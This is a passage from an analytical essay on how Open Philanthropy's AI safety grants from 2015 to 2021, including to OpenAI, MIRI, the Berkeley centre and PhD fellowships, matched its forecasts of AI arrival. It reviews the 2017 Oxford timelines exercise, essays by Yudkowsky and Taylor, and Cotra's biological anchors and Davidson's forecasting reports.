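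Other reasons for the grant depended less on an early date. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought that being close to a leading developer would help it respond to many possible situations. It also hoped to make safety research more respectable and to improve careers for people who wanted to do it. A funder with a median date of 2080 could have valued those things too, but would have had much less reason to pay $30 million for a few years of influence over one organisation, since other organisations might well be leading the field by then.

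Personal ties may also have made the grant more likely. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships could have allowed a partnership that Open Philanthropy couldn't have arranged elsewhere, or led it to judge OpenAI too kindly. They don't change how long the grant would take to pay off, but they are a reason to doubt that it resulted from the forecast alone.

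#### Did the grant do harm?

People worried that the grant to OpenAI would do harm soon after it was made. At a San Francisco research event in June 2017, an audience member asked whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome, given that its work looked a lot like building general AI (transcript in GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing" and said he had concerns. But many of the best researchers and most prestigious jobs were in industry, and Open Philanthropy couldn't make a grant to Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs. It could make one to OpenAI, and it wanted a say in what kind of organisation OpenAI became. Open Philanthropy had discussed the pros and cons beforehand with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, among others.

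Karnofsky also rejected the idea that safety research was in a race with capabilities research. He thought safety research would become more tractable as powerful AI got closer, and that ten years of pure safety research before any progress in capabilities would be of quite questionable value. If he was right, faster progress at OpenAI would do less harm than the critics feared, because some of the most useful safety work could only be done when powerful AI was closer.

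The argument intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT and large technology companies began to compete openly. Critics said that even a tiny contribution to that competition could outweigh whatever the board seat achieved. Defenders answered that $30 million was small compared with OpenAI's later resources, and that a modest increase in its attention to safety justified a very small increase in speed. One defender thought the money mattered less than the implied endorsement, which might have encouraged people who cared about AI risk to work at OpenAI. The same defender guessed that these employees had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but that most of them would have worked there without the grant. Karnofsky later said he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he found the question highly debatable.

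Whether the grant to OpenAI helped or harmed depends mainly on how OpenAI would have behaved, and how fast it would have moved, without Open Philanthropy's involvement. Nobody can observe that, and estimates of both effects are little more than guesses. The timing is easier to judge, because the grant had its effects within a few years either way, which makes it a fast grant.

Harm of this kind would also reduce the value of the slow grants. In the earlier invented example, a grant with a ten-year lag was in time for half of the near worlds. If all the arrival dates move two years closer, that share falls to 40%.

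### Students, centres and the 20-year criterion

Dewey, who later investigated the 2018 fellowship grant, said in his 2017 talk that Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the biggest difference if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a person can, arrived soon. A major criterion for its work was therefore whether it would be useful if AGI arrived within about 20 years. This is direct evidence that the near scenario influenced the choice of grants as well as the size of the budget.

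Dewey said that building an academic community could obviously bring benefits over many decades. He thought it was also among the best ways to get experts ready on short timelines, because doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills and could start on safety problems straight away.

How well this works depends on how short the timelines are. By the rule used above, the 2018 class would reach its main influence around 2028, eight years before 2036. That would satisfy Dewey's criterion, which doesn't distinguish between AI that arrives in 2022 and AI that arrives in 2036. Some fellows could contribute sooner. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for that class lists Aditi Raghunathan as a second-year student already working on provably reliable machine learning, and Chris Maddison as both a student and a research scientist at DeepMind. If we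 give all three fellowship classes a lag of five years instead of ten, only seven of the 15 grants are slow, which is no longer a majority. Open Philanthropy recorded $2,325,000 for the 2019 class and $2,300,000 for the 2020 class, each nearly twice the amount for the first class.

Open Philanthropy gave the students in the fellowship a broad mandate to work out which research would be most valuable, and planned one or two gatherings a year so they could form a community. A funder mainly worried about AI in the early 2020s would probably have told the students more about what to work on.

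Students also need supervisors. Dewey described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a new field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. The Berkeley centre was meant to help with this. It was led by Stuart Russell, a co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's main hopes, given on its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* page, were that more researchers would take up safety and that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure safety's place within AI research. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one technical adviser. That forecast could track the centre's growth, but not whether the centre would affect advanced AI in time.

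Open Philanthropy later gave the centre $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs. It also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hired machine learning researchers to work with the centre. A year of those researchers' time could have produced results quickly, so the ten-year lag is probably too long for part of the $705,000.

Karnofsky's remarks from 2017 fit a longer horizon than Dewey's criterion. At the June event he said the ultimate goal of the AI work was to reduce "some very small, very far off risks", and that for AI and severe pandemics, the only thing one could do was "the really big long-term thing". At a second event in December, he said Open Philanthropy had no idea when or whether highly capable AI would arrive, but saw a decent chance of it within our lifetimes (GiveWell 2018, transcript). He wanted fields full of people who had spent their entire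 lives thinking about what could happen.

Nobody can spend a whole life preparing for something that arrives in 15 years. These were informal answers to an audience of donors, so I wouldn't put much weight on any single phrase, and "within our lifetimes" doesn't contradict a 10% chance within 20 years. But someone who listened to Karnofsky in 2017 could easily have come away thinking that Open Philanthropy was preparing for AI several decades away, while someone who listened to Dewey could have thought the opposite.

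As in 2016, Karnofsky also valued early safety research for the community it built, which is a reason to fund people even if advanced AI arrives soon. On this view, a quick research result in 2018 might be worth little even if AI arrived soon, but a researcher who finished training in time might be worth a lot.

Other grants could bring people into the field faster. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to provide stipends and guidance to programmers considering a move into AI safety, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. A working programmer might become useful within a year or two. The grant was about an eighth as large as the funding for the first fellowship class.

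### MIRI and work that suited a later date

The main grants to MIRI are the hardest to reconcile with Dewey's criterion. In 2016 MIRI's main programme, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. One of its topics was how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics review five recent results, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers strongly agreed that this work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

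That judgement was part of a generally unfavourable assessment. The reviewers compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. The near scenario therefore counted against MIRI in 2016, but we can't tell how much it reduced the grant.

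A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, for two reasons unrelated to whether the research would help if AI came soon. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's result on "logical induction", which came from the same theoretical programme. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical but now saw a more robust case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Second, it had made several other large grants by then, so it worried less that this one would look like a special endorsement.

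The later renewals were even larger per year. Open Philanthropy based the 2019 amount on the combined judgements of a committee, and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It used the same procedure in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. The four grants total $14.6 million, more than half of the slow money in the table.

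The ten-year lag is still a guess, since some benefits of funding MIRI could come early. MIRI had begun a second programme on machine learning in 2016, and Open Philanthropy hoped that MIRI's research might improve as a result. Open Philanthropy also valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and believed MIRI had drawn useful people into the field. But the advisers had reviewed MIRI's theoretical research, which they thought suited a world in which AI came later or by another route.

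### The other funders

The other funders had much less money, so including them wouldn't change the overall shares much. Adding Musk's part of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, nearly $6 million, raises the fast share from 27% to 30%.

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Tallinn paid for a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2017, the year the Long-Term Future Fund started. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first $2 million and everything the Long-Term Future Fund spent in 2020 had also gone to fast grants, the fast share would be 32%. This figure leaves out Tallinn's other gifts. Small grants can also be slow, since either fund could pay for part of a doctorate.

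Other funders also gave to the same recipients. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of MIRI's 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy, and other people who had made money from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy made small general grants to the Future of Life Institute, between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020, which it lists in *Future of Life Institute* under global catastrophic risks rather than AI. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, so the other funders could have filled only part of a gap in its fast grants.

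## Shorter private forecasts and early warnings, 2017 to 2019

While Open Philanthropy was making these grants, its published forecast was at least a 10% chance by 2036, but some of the people it funded or consulted expected AI much sooner. Most of the evidence for this became public only in December 2025, when former colleagues compared memories in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

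### The 2017 exercise in Oxford

Toby Ord contributed the best evidence to that discussion. In 2017 he ran an exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, which received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy that year. He asked well-known staff members, though not the director, Nick Bostrom, to each draw a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was to arrive by each future year. Nobody saw anyone else's curve during the exercise. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord's own was 2034.

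Six of the eight people therefore gave at least even odds of AGI by 2036. That is consistent with "at least 10%" but would justify a very different set of grants. In Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models, at even odds, an extra unit of work on the early case is worth 15 times as much as one on the later case under the direct model, and three times as much under the growth model. Under the growth model, work on the early case is worth more once the chance of early arrival passes 25%.

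Cotton-Barratt's figures came from the same institute, where the median answer in 2015 implied at most about an 18% chance that AI would arrive within 20 years. Opinion in Oxford may have changed a lot in two years, but different people may have answered, and Ord didn't say how his exercise defined AGI.

Eight people is also a very small sample. The middle date stays at 2034 if any one of them is left out, but missing people are a bigger problem. If four more colleagues had taken part and all had chosen dates after 2054, the middle date would have been about 2044. The eight also worked together, so their views were not independent even if they drew their curves separately, and people who join such an institute are probably more worried about AI than most. Each person's median date also leaves out most of what their curve contained. The person who chose 2079 might still have given AGI a 10%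 chance of arriving in the 2020s, which is the sort of information Ord later argued that planners need. The exercise shows that short forecasts were common among researchers whom Open Philanthropy funded, but it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed.

Ord was reading from saved curves, which showed that his median in 2017 had been 17 years away. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, wrote from memory in the same discussion that it had been 15. MacAskill also thought that his own views on timelines at the time had been wrong.

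### The alarm of 2017 and a confidential talk

MacAskill called this period the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017". One participant remembered that it began when a couple of leading machine learning researchers who worked on safety started to argue that AGI would arrive within about five years. They thought making existing kinds of neural network much larger would achieve most of what was needed. DeepMind's AlphaGo had also beaten a top Go player in 2016, and by the end of 2017 its successor AlphaZero had surpassed it by training only on games against itself. The participant thought the researchers had been right about scale but had predicted AGI far too early.

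According to the same participant, many other people had timelines of 10 to 20 years, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff. If those were median dates, the advisers gave the near scenario roughly even odds or better. Karnofsky had based his 10% largely on conversations with advisers, so the published figure may have been well below what some of them believed. But he may have talked to different advisers, or their views may have changed after May 2016.

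Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a private talk in 2018. The hosts, roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI, wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

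This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier. It includes no names or numbers, and nobody else can check it. It doesn't establish what the hosts meant by "short" or whether anyone at Open Philanthropy agreed with them. The participant believed that this kind of confidentiality had strongly affected what Open Philanthropy signalled about its beliefs, but that is an interpretation.

The hosts' fear was reasonable, since someone who hears that AGI may be ten years away can respond by starting a company to build it. But secrecy also prevents other funders from adjusting their plans to a forecast and critics from finding mistakes in it. One person replied by suggesting publishing hashes, short codes computed from a text that reveal nothing about it but let the writer later prove what it said. In a similar argument in 2019, someone proposed publishing the probabilities and whatever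 reasoning was harmless.

If the memory is accurate, the public forecast is a poor standard for judging the grants. A funder that privately gave even odds of AI by 2036 would have needed a better reason to fund ten-year projects than one that gave 10%. Secrecy might also have given the funder a reason to avoid a sudden move into two-year projects, since that would have revealed a good deal about its timeline to outsiders. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy chose slow grants for this reason.

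### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for agreement

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which argued for acting early and was aimed at people who wanted to leave safety work until AGI was visibly close. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look panicky, so they glance at each other, and everyone sees calm faces.

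He wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it makes leaving socially safe because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that nothing would do the same for AGI except an AGI that was already running, and that people could dispute every earlier sign. If everyone did somehow come to agree, the work would no longer be neglected, and a person who had waited would be too late to help much.

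Much of the essay is about how badly people predict when something will be invented. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't yet know how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1, where the expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

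Yudkowsky also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that no system would reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent score was 50% to 60%. Within months a paper reported up to 70%, much closer to the predicted limit, though the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote.

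Yudkowsky also cited a 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, but it is weaker evidence than he made it sound. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 44 years, while those asked when every occupation could be automated gave 121 years. Yudkowsky concluded that respondents were producing estimates they had no way to make. Readers pointed out that the second group had first given dates for several individual occupations, including one they expected to be automated especially late. They may then have put "all occupations" later still to stay consistent. This could explain part of the gap, but answers that depend this much on how the question is asked are still not much use to a funder.

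Yudkowsky's historical examples also all involve inventions that came sooner than someone expected. In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader objected that AI had the opposite record, having been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky didn't count how often predictions err in each direction, but he probably didn't need to, because his argument against waiting works as long as early surprises are reasonably common.

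#### How much warning would have been enough?

One of his predictions did worse. He listed an AI that seems smart in conversation among the signs that would convince leading researchers, and treated it as roughly the same as already having AGI. In late 2022, ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation to many people, and companies and the public reacted strongly. This was a sort of alarm, though people still disagreed about what it meant.

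Whether that alarm came too late depends on how long a grant takes to produce results. A grant made in early 2023 that took one to three years would have produced them by 2026. A doctoral fellowship that began in 2023, with the ten-year lag estimated earlier, would have its main influence around 2033, a year before the middle date in Ord's exercise. So Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger for slow work than for fast work. But even fast work would need people whose training someone had funded years earlier.

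The essay did not attack Open Philanthropy's slow grants. Open Philanthropy had been funding the field since 2015 without waiting for agreement, and Yudkowsky listed its AI fellowship among the resources at the end.

The essay undermines the case for favouring slow grants until a clear warning comes. If Yudkowsky was right, a funder needs some fast grants running all the time. He also doubted that people who plan to act later usually do so. In MIRI's early years, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" when that year came. He advised anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they could devise with current technology. A funder could regularly write a similar plan for its grants.

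### Taylor's case that incentives shorten forecasts

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI in 2017, argued that people should distrust short forecasts. Her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" is about who gains when people believe in early AGI, and says little about the technical case for it. She wrote that projects that promise quick results raise more money, and her main example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Taylor also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of 1982, which spent about $400 million trying to build AI through parallel logic programming. Both projects failed, and fear of falling behind Japan had helped justify more AI spending elsewhere.

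She was also suspicious of secrecy. She had heard people say that they had to discuss AGI strategy in private so that others wouldn't get the wrong ideas, and she thought such claims generally had little evidence behind them. The hosts of the 2018 talk reportedly gave a very similar reason. Outsiders can't tell whether people who give this reason are sincerely worried about starting a race or just want to avoid criticism.

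Several readers replied that there were also incentives to give long forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other leading researchers were saying publicly that AGI was far off. Many in the field remembered earlier periods when hype had collapsed and funding had fallen as a result, so a long forecast was the respectable one. A researcher could also say that AGI was distant but that narrower AI would transform the economy, and get most of the benefit of hype without defending an early date. Taylor showed that there was a motive for short forecasts, but not that it was stronger than the motives for long ones.

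The technical disagreement was large. A draft estimate cited in the discussion gave a 99% probability that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. One critic put that probability at about 50%, and thought there was a 5% to 10% chance that training would take many fewer. Knowing who profits from the answer could not settle the question. Six years later, a commenter who had been sceptical of AI hype wrote that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction.

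If funders had accepted Taylor's argument, they would have had more reason to make grants that were slow to produce results. Some people around her were already worried that short timelines discouraged long-term work. One commenter said that "but timelines are short" had become a common response to long-term proposals, with "short" usually meaning 5 to 25 years. The commenter thought plans should still be useful if the world was much the same in 70 years. So by 2019 people in these circles were openly arguing about how long work should take to produce results, but mostly when discussing careers and personal plans.

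### Few critics examined the grants

Almost nobody at the time seems to have publicly compared Open Philanthropy's grants with its forecast. Yudkowsky's detailed attack on its forecasting came only in 2021, after the biological anchors report. Larks, a pseudonymous donor with a background in institutional investment, came closest to being an independent auditor. Every year for six years, Larks reviewed AI safety organisations, reading many papers and comparing each organisation's output with its budget.

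This was a useful check on established research groups but a poor one on slow grants, since a student or a new centre may produce nothing for years and still turn out well. In the 2018 review, Larks wrote that most of the published work by Open Philanthropy's seven doctoral fellows did not seem very relevant to safety, with some exceptions, but acknowledged that it was probably too early to judge. By 2019 Larks had a conflict of interest and declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy's grantmaking.

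Larks's complaints about Open Philanthropy were mainly about other things. It sometimes limited itself to 50% or 60% of what a charity needed, which Larks thought could leave valuable projects unfunded. Larks also noted that it had listed only four AI grants for 2019, down from 11 for 2018, although the 2019 total was higher. Making fewer, larger grants fits Open Philanthropy's shortage of staff.

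Larks often leaned towards slow work over fast work. In the 2017 review, Larks called MIRI's announced shift towards machine learning a mistake, because few others would do its theoretical research. In 2018 Larks was unsure how to compare research on current systems with direct reasoning about superintelligence. Larks, the most persistent outside reviewer, ended the 2019 review by wishing for more grants to PhD students who wanted to work on AI safety, which are the grants that now look easiest to criticise as slow.

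Larks gave three reasons for stopping: the reviews took too much time, the conflicts of interest had multiplied, and large donors now funded the field much better. A small donor's gift to an organisation that the large donors already supported would mostly replace their money, and if they had rejected an organisation, the small donor was probably wrong to like it.

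## The biological anchors report and the forecasts of 2020 and 2021

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast gave a minimum probability for one date, 2036, and none for later decades. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast that ran to 2100. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train a single AI model capable of transforming the world. She guessed how much computation the training would take by using "anchors", which are quantities from biology such as the computation in a human brain.

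Cotra measured computation in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train the model with 2020 methods, and lowered that figure for each later year to allow for better algorithms. She then projected how many FLOP would be available for the largest training run, given the price of hardware and what a company or government would be willing to spend. The probability for any year is the chance that the FLOP available equal or exceed the FLOP needed.

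Computation is easier to measure than ideas or data, and it had grown much faster than the efficiency of algorithms. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, says in its guide to the report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, that computation had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 44 since 2012.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report, Cotra thought transformative AI might be more likely to come from many interacting systems than from one giant training run, much as the industrial revolution came from many interacting technologies. She still found the single run useful as a rough upper bound, because it is a brute-force method and somebody might find a cheaper one first.

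### How much computation the anchors imply

Cotra put most of her weight on three "neural network" anchors. These start from her estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which drew on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 designs would need ten times as much computation per second. A network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), slightly fewer than the connections in a human brain. Results from smaller networks suggested that training it would take about 10¹³ examples.

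It is much harder to say how long each example has to be. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. On a slot machine the answer is about a second, but for someone starting a company it might be ten years. Cotra found everything from one second to several years plausible, and named this as her biggest source of uncertainty. The three anchors differ only in the horizon they assume, and the calculation for each is:

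training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The medium-horizon anchor has a typical horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 32,000 and by 10¹³ gives about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's median was ten times higher, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying the middle values. A horizon of 32 seconds would reduce the formula's result to a thousandth, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

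| Anchor | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Weight | Time for the need to halve | Largest improvement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
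| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Each weight is the probability that its anchor best describes the minimum computation needed. The weights add up to 90%. The remaining 10% is the probability that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The lifetime anchor treats childhood and early adulthood as a training run. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading.

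For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10²¹ animals, each with a brain about the size of a nematode worm's, by 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal and by the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons first appeared. She thought people could probably use less computation than evolution had, since image recognition and motor control had already taken far less to train than to evolve.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's processing speed but gives the model only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Cotra was sceptical because the same reasoning implied that a model that could learn new video games about as well as a person should cost about $2.25 million, and nobody had produced one.

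She considered the long horizon a cautious default and the medium horizon the most likely. Several researchers argued for the short horizon because they thought that learning to predict what comes next, as language models do, might account for most of the training computation. Anyone convinced by this argument would expect AI much sooner.

Cotra also lowered the odds of a very early arrival. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of about $1 million. She reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted values from there up to 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

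Little evidence supported the upper part of that range. At 2020 prices, 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost about $10 billion, and no published training run had cost much more than AlphaStar's.

### From computation to a date

To estimate how fast algorithms would improve, Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with halving times of two to three and a half years, because researchers can't directly optimise the computation needed to train a model nobody has trained yet. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra said she had spent very little time on this part of the forecast.

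She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double about every two years after that, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. The requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years, so it falls by a factor of about 1,000 over 20 years and reaches its limit of 3 × 10³¹ around 2040. If it halved every year, it would reach that limit around 2030. The table compares both versions with the compute that the budget for the largest training run could buy, starting from a 2020 price of about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP.

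| Year | FLOP needed, halving every two years | FLOP needed, halving every year | FLOP that the largest run could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 9 × 10³² | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10³¹ |

In 2030, the model needs about a thirtieth as much computation with the faster halving time as with the slower one. But it becomes affordable around 2044 in both versions, because the computation needed stops falling before hardware and budgets catch up. The faster rate changes the date only if the limit on improvement changes too. If the computation needed halved every year with no limit, the model would become affordable around 2036, at the edge of the near scenario.

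A shorter horizon has a similar effect. With Cotra's own halving time, the median for the short-horizon anchor also becomes affordable around 2036.

These dates are approximate. Cotra's curves flatten gradually as they approach their limits, so the halving time matters somewhat more in her model than in this one. She also gave each anchor a wide range of possible values, so the medium-horizon anchor contributes some probability to the 2020s and some to the end of the century. Still, changing two of her more loosely supported assumptions is enough to move the central date of her favourite anchor by eight years.

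### What the report predicted

With all the anchors combined, the chance that somebody could afford the necessary training run was 10% by 2031. It reached 50% in 2052 and nearly 80% at the end of the century. Cotra thought the reasons for an earlier or later arrival roughly cancelled out, and rounded her median date for transformative AI to 2050. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest.

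The near part of this forecast agrees with the one from 2016. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives about a 20% chance by 2036, twice Karnofsky's minimum, and about 27% by 2040, 20 years after the report. Cotra's forecast also gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within 11 years of the report, which someone who remembered only the median, three decades away, could easily miss.

Cotra believed that the model somewhat overstated the chance of an early arrival, since obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. She also thought it understated the chance of a late one, since researchers would have time to find other routes. Her own probability for 2036 may therefore have been a little below 20%, which is still well within "at least 10%".

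Other people put different numbers into the model and got very different dates. Astral Codex Ten changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and hardware progress, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of these changes shifted the date in opposite directions, so the small move doesn't show that the model is insensitive to its inputs.

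Hadshar used answers from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, who are skilled general forecasters, predicted some of the same trends. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. With those inputs, the median moves to about 2090, and the chance is about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050, which implies roughly 8% by 2036.

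The estimate of FLOP needed in 2020 matters even more. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's estimate was far too high. He remembers getting a median of about 2030 when he changed the inputs to match his own views. The same method can therefore produce median dates 60 years apart. It is useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about, but someone who trusts the 2050 median is mostly trusting Cotra's judgement about horizons and weights.

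### Davidson's estimate from past research

In 2021 Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, tried to forecast AI without relying on any theory of how it would work. Open Philanthropy describes his report on "semi-informative priors" as taking an outside view, based on what the history of other technologies suggests about AI. A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's priors were "semi-informative" because they used a few basic facts, such as how long people had been trying to build AI, but not the achievements of current systems.

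The simplest version treats each year of research as an attempt that might succeed. Every failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will work, but never to zero. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, and n years have passed without success, then:

chance of success in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + N − 1)

If serious attempts began in 1956, 64 years had passed by 2020. A well-known rule from the mathematician Laplace would give the first AI researchers a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding within a year, and about a 20% chance of success by 2036. But such a high chance in the first year is hard to believe. Davidson's central choice for that year was about 1 in 300, which lowers the chance of success by 2036 to about 4%.

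Davidson also considered measuring effort by research or computation instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the attempts ever made, which raised the estimated chance. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

That is slightly below Karnofsky's 10%, but the two figures do not seriously conflict. Davidson was estimating when AI could do virtually any mental task as well as a person, which is a stricter standard than transformative AI, and he deliberately ignored how capable AI systems had become. Even so, his estimate was too high to support claims that an early arrival was almost impossible, though it is less help in choosing between 10% and 40%.

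### Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities and the choice of grants

Karnofsky updated his forecast in 2021, after both reports. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. This gave him a later median date than Cotra's report and a lower probability by 2100.

His minimum probability of transformative AI by 2036 had stayed at 10% for five years. If his estimate in 2016 had been exactly 10%, spread evenly over the next 20 years, five years without transformative AI should have lowered it to just under 8%. Keeping the minimum at 10% was therefore a slight increase, unless his actual estimate had been well above 10% all along.

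Karnofsky also expressed sympathy for someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40% to 50%. He evidently considered that view reasonable, though he didn't adopt it. Different probabilities within this range favour different grants.

The version of the opening section's invented example in which fast work keeps half its value if AI arrives late shows how. In 2021, only 15 years remained until 2036, so a slow grant with a ten-year lag would produce results in time in a third of the near worlds instead of half.

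| Chance of AI by 2036 | Fast grant | Slow grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| 13% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 40% | 2.30 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 1.33 |

At 10% the slow grant is slightly better, and at 40% the fast grant is nearly twice as good. The two grants are equally good at 13%, down from 17% in the original example, because the slow grant now has less time. A funder who held the 10% view in 2016 and kept it had more reason to make fast grants in 2021, even if nothing about AI had changed.

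Wrongly picking the slow grant also loses more than wrongly picking the fast one. If the chance is really 10%, a funder who picks the fast grant loses 0.12. If it is really 40%, a funder who picks the slow grant loses 1.03, almost nine times as much. So a funder who couldn't decide between those probabilities should have favoured fast grants.

This conclusion depends partly on the example's assumption that a dollar has five times as much effect in the near scenario. If it has only twice as much, the two grants are equally good at a probability of 27%, and the fast grant is still better at 40%. If a dollar has the same effect in both scenarios, the break-even probability is 43%, which is inside the range that Karnofsky found reasonable. To choose a grant, a funder would then need to decide whether the probability was 40% or 50%, and none of the forecasts of 2020 and 2021 was nearly precise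 enough for that.

A funder can also mix the two kinds of grant, but the mix should be noticeably different at a 10% probability of near-term AI than at 50%, unless there were too few good grants that would produce results quickly.

### What the reports said about their use

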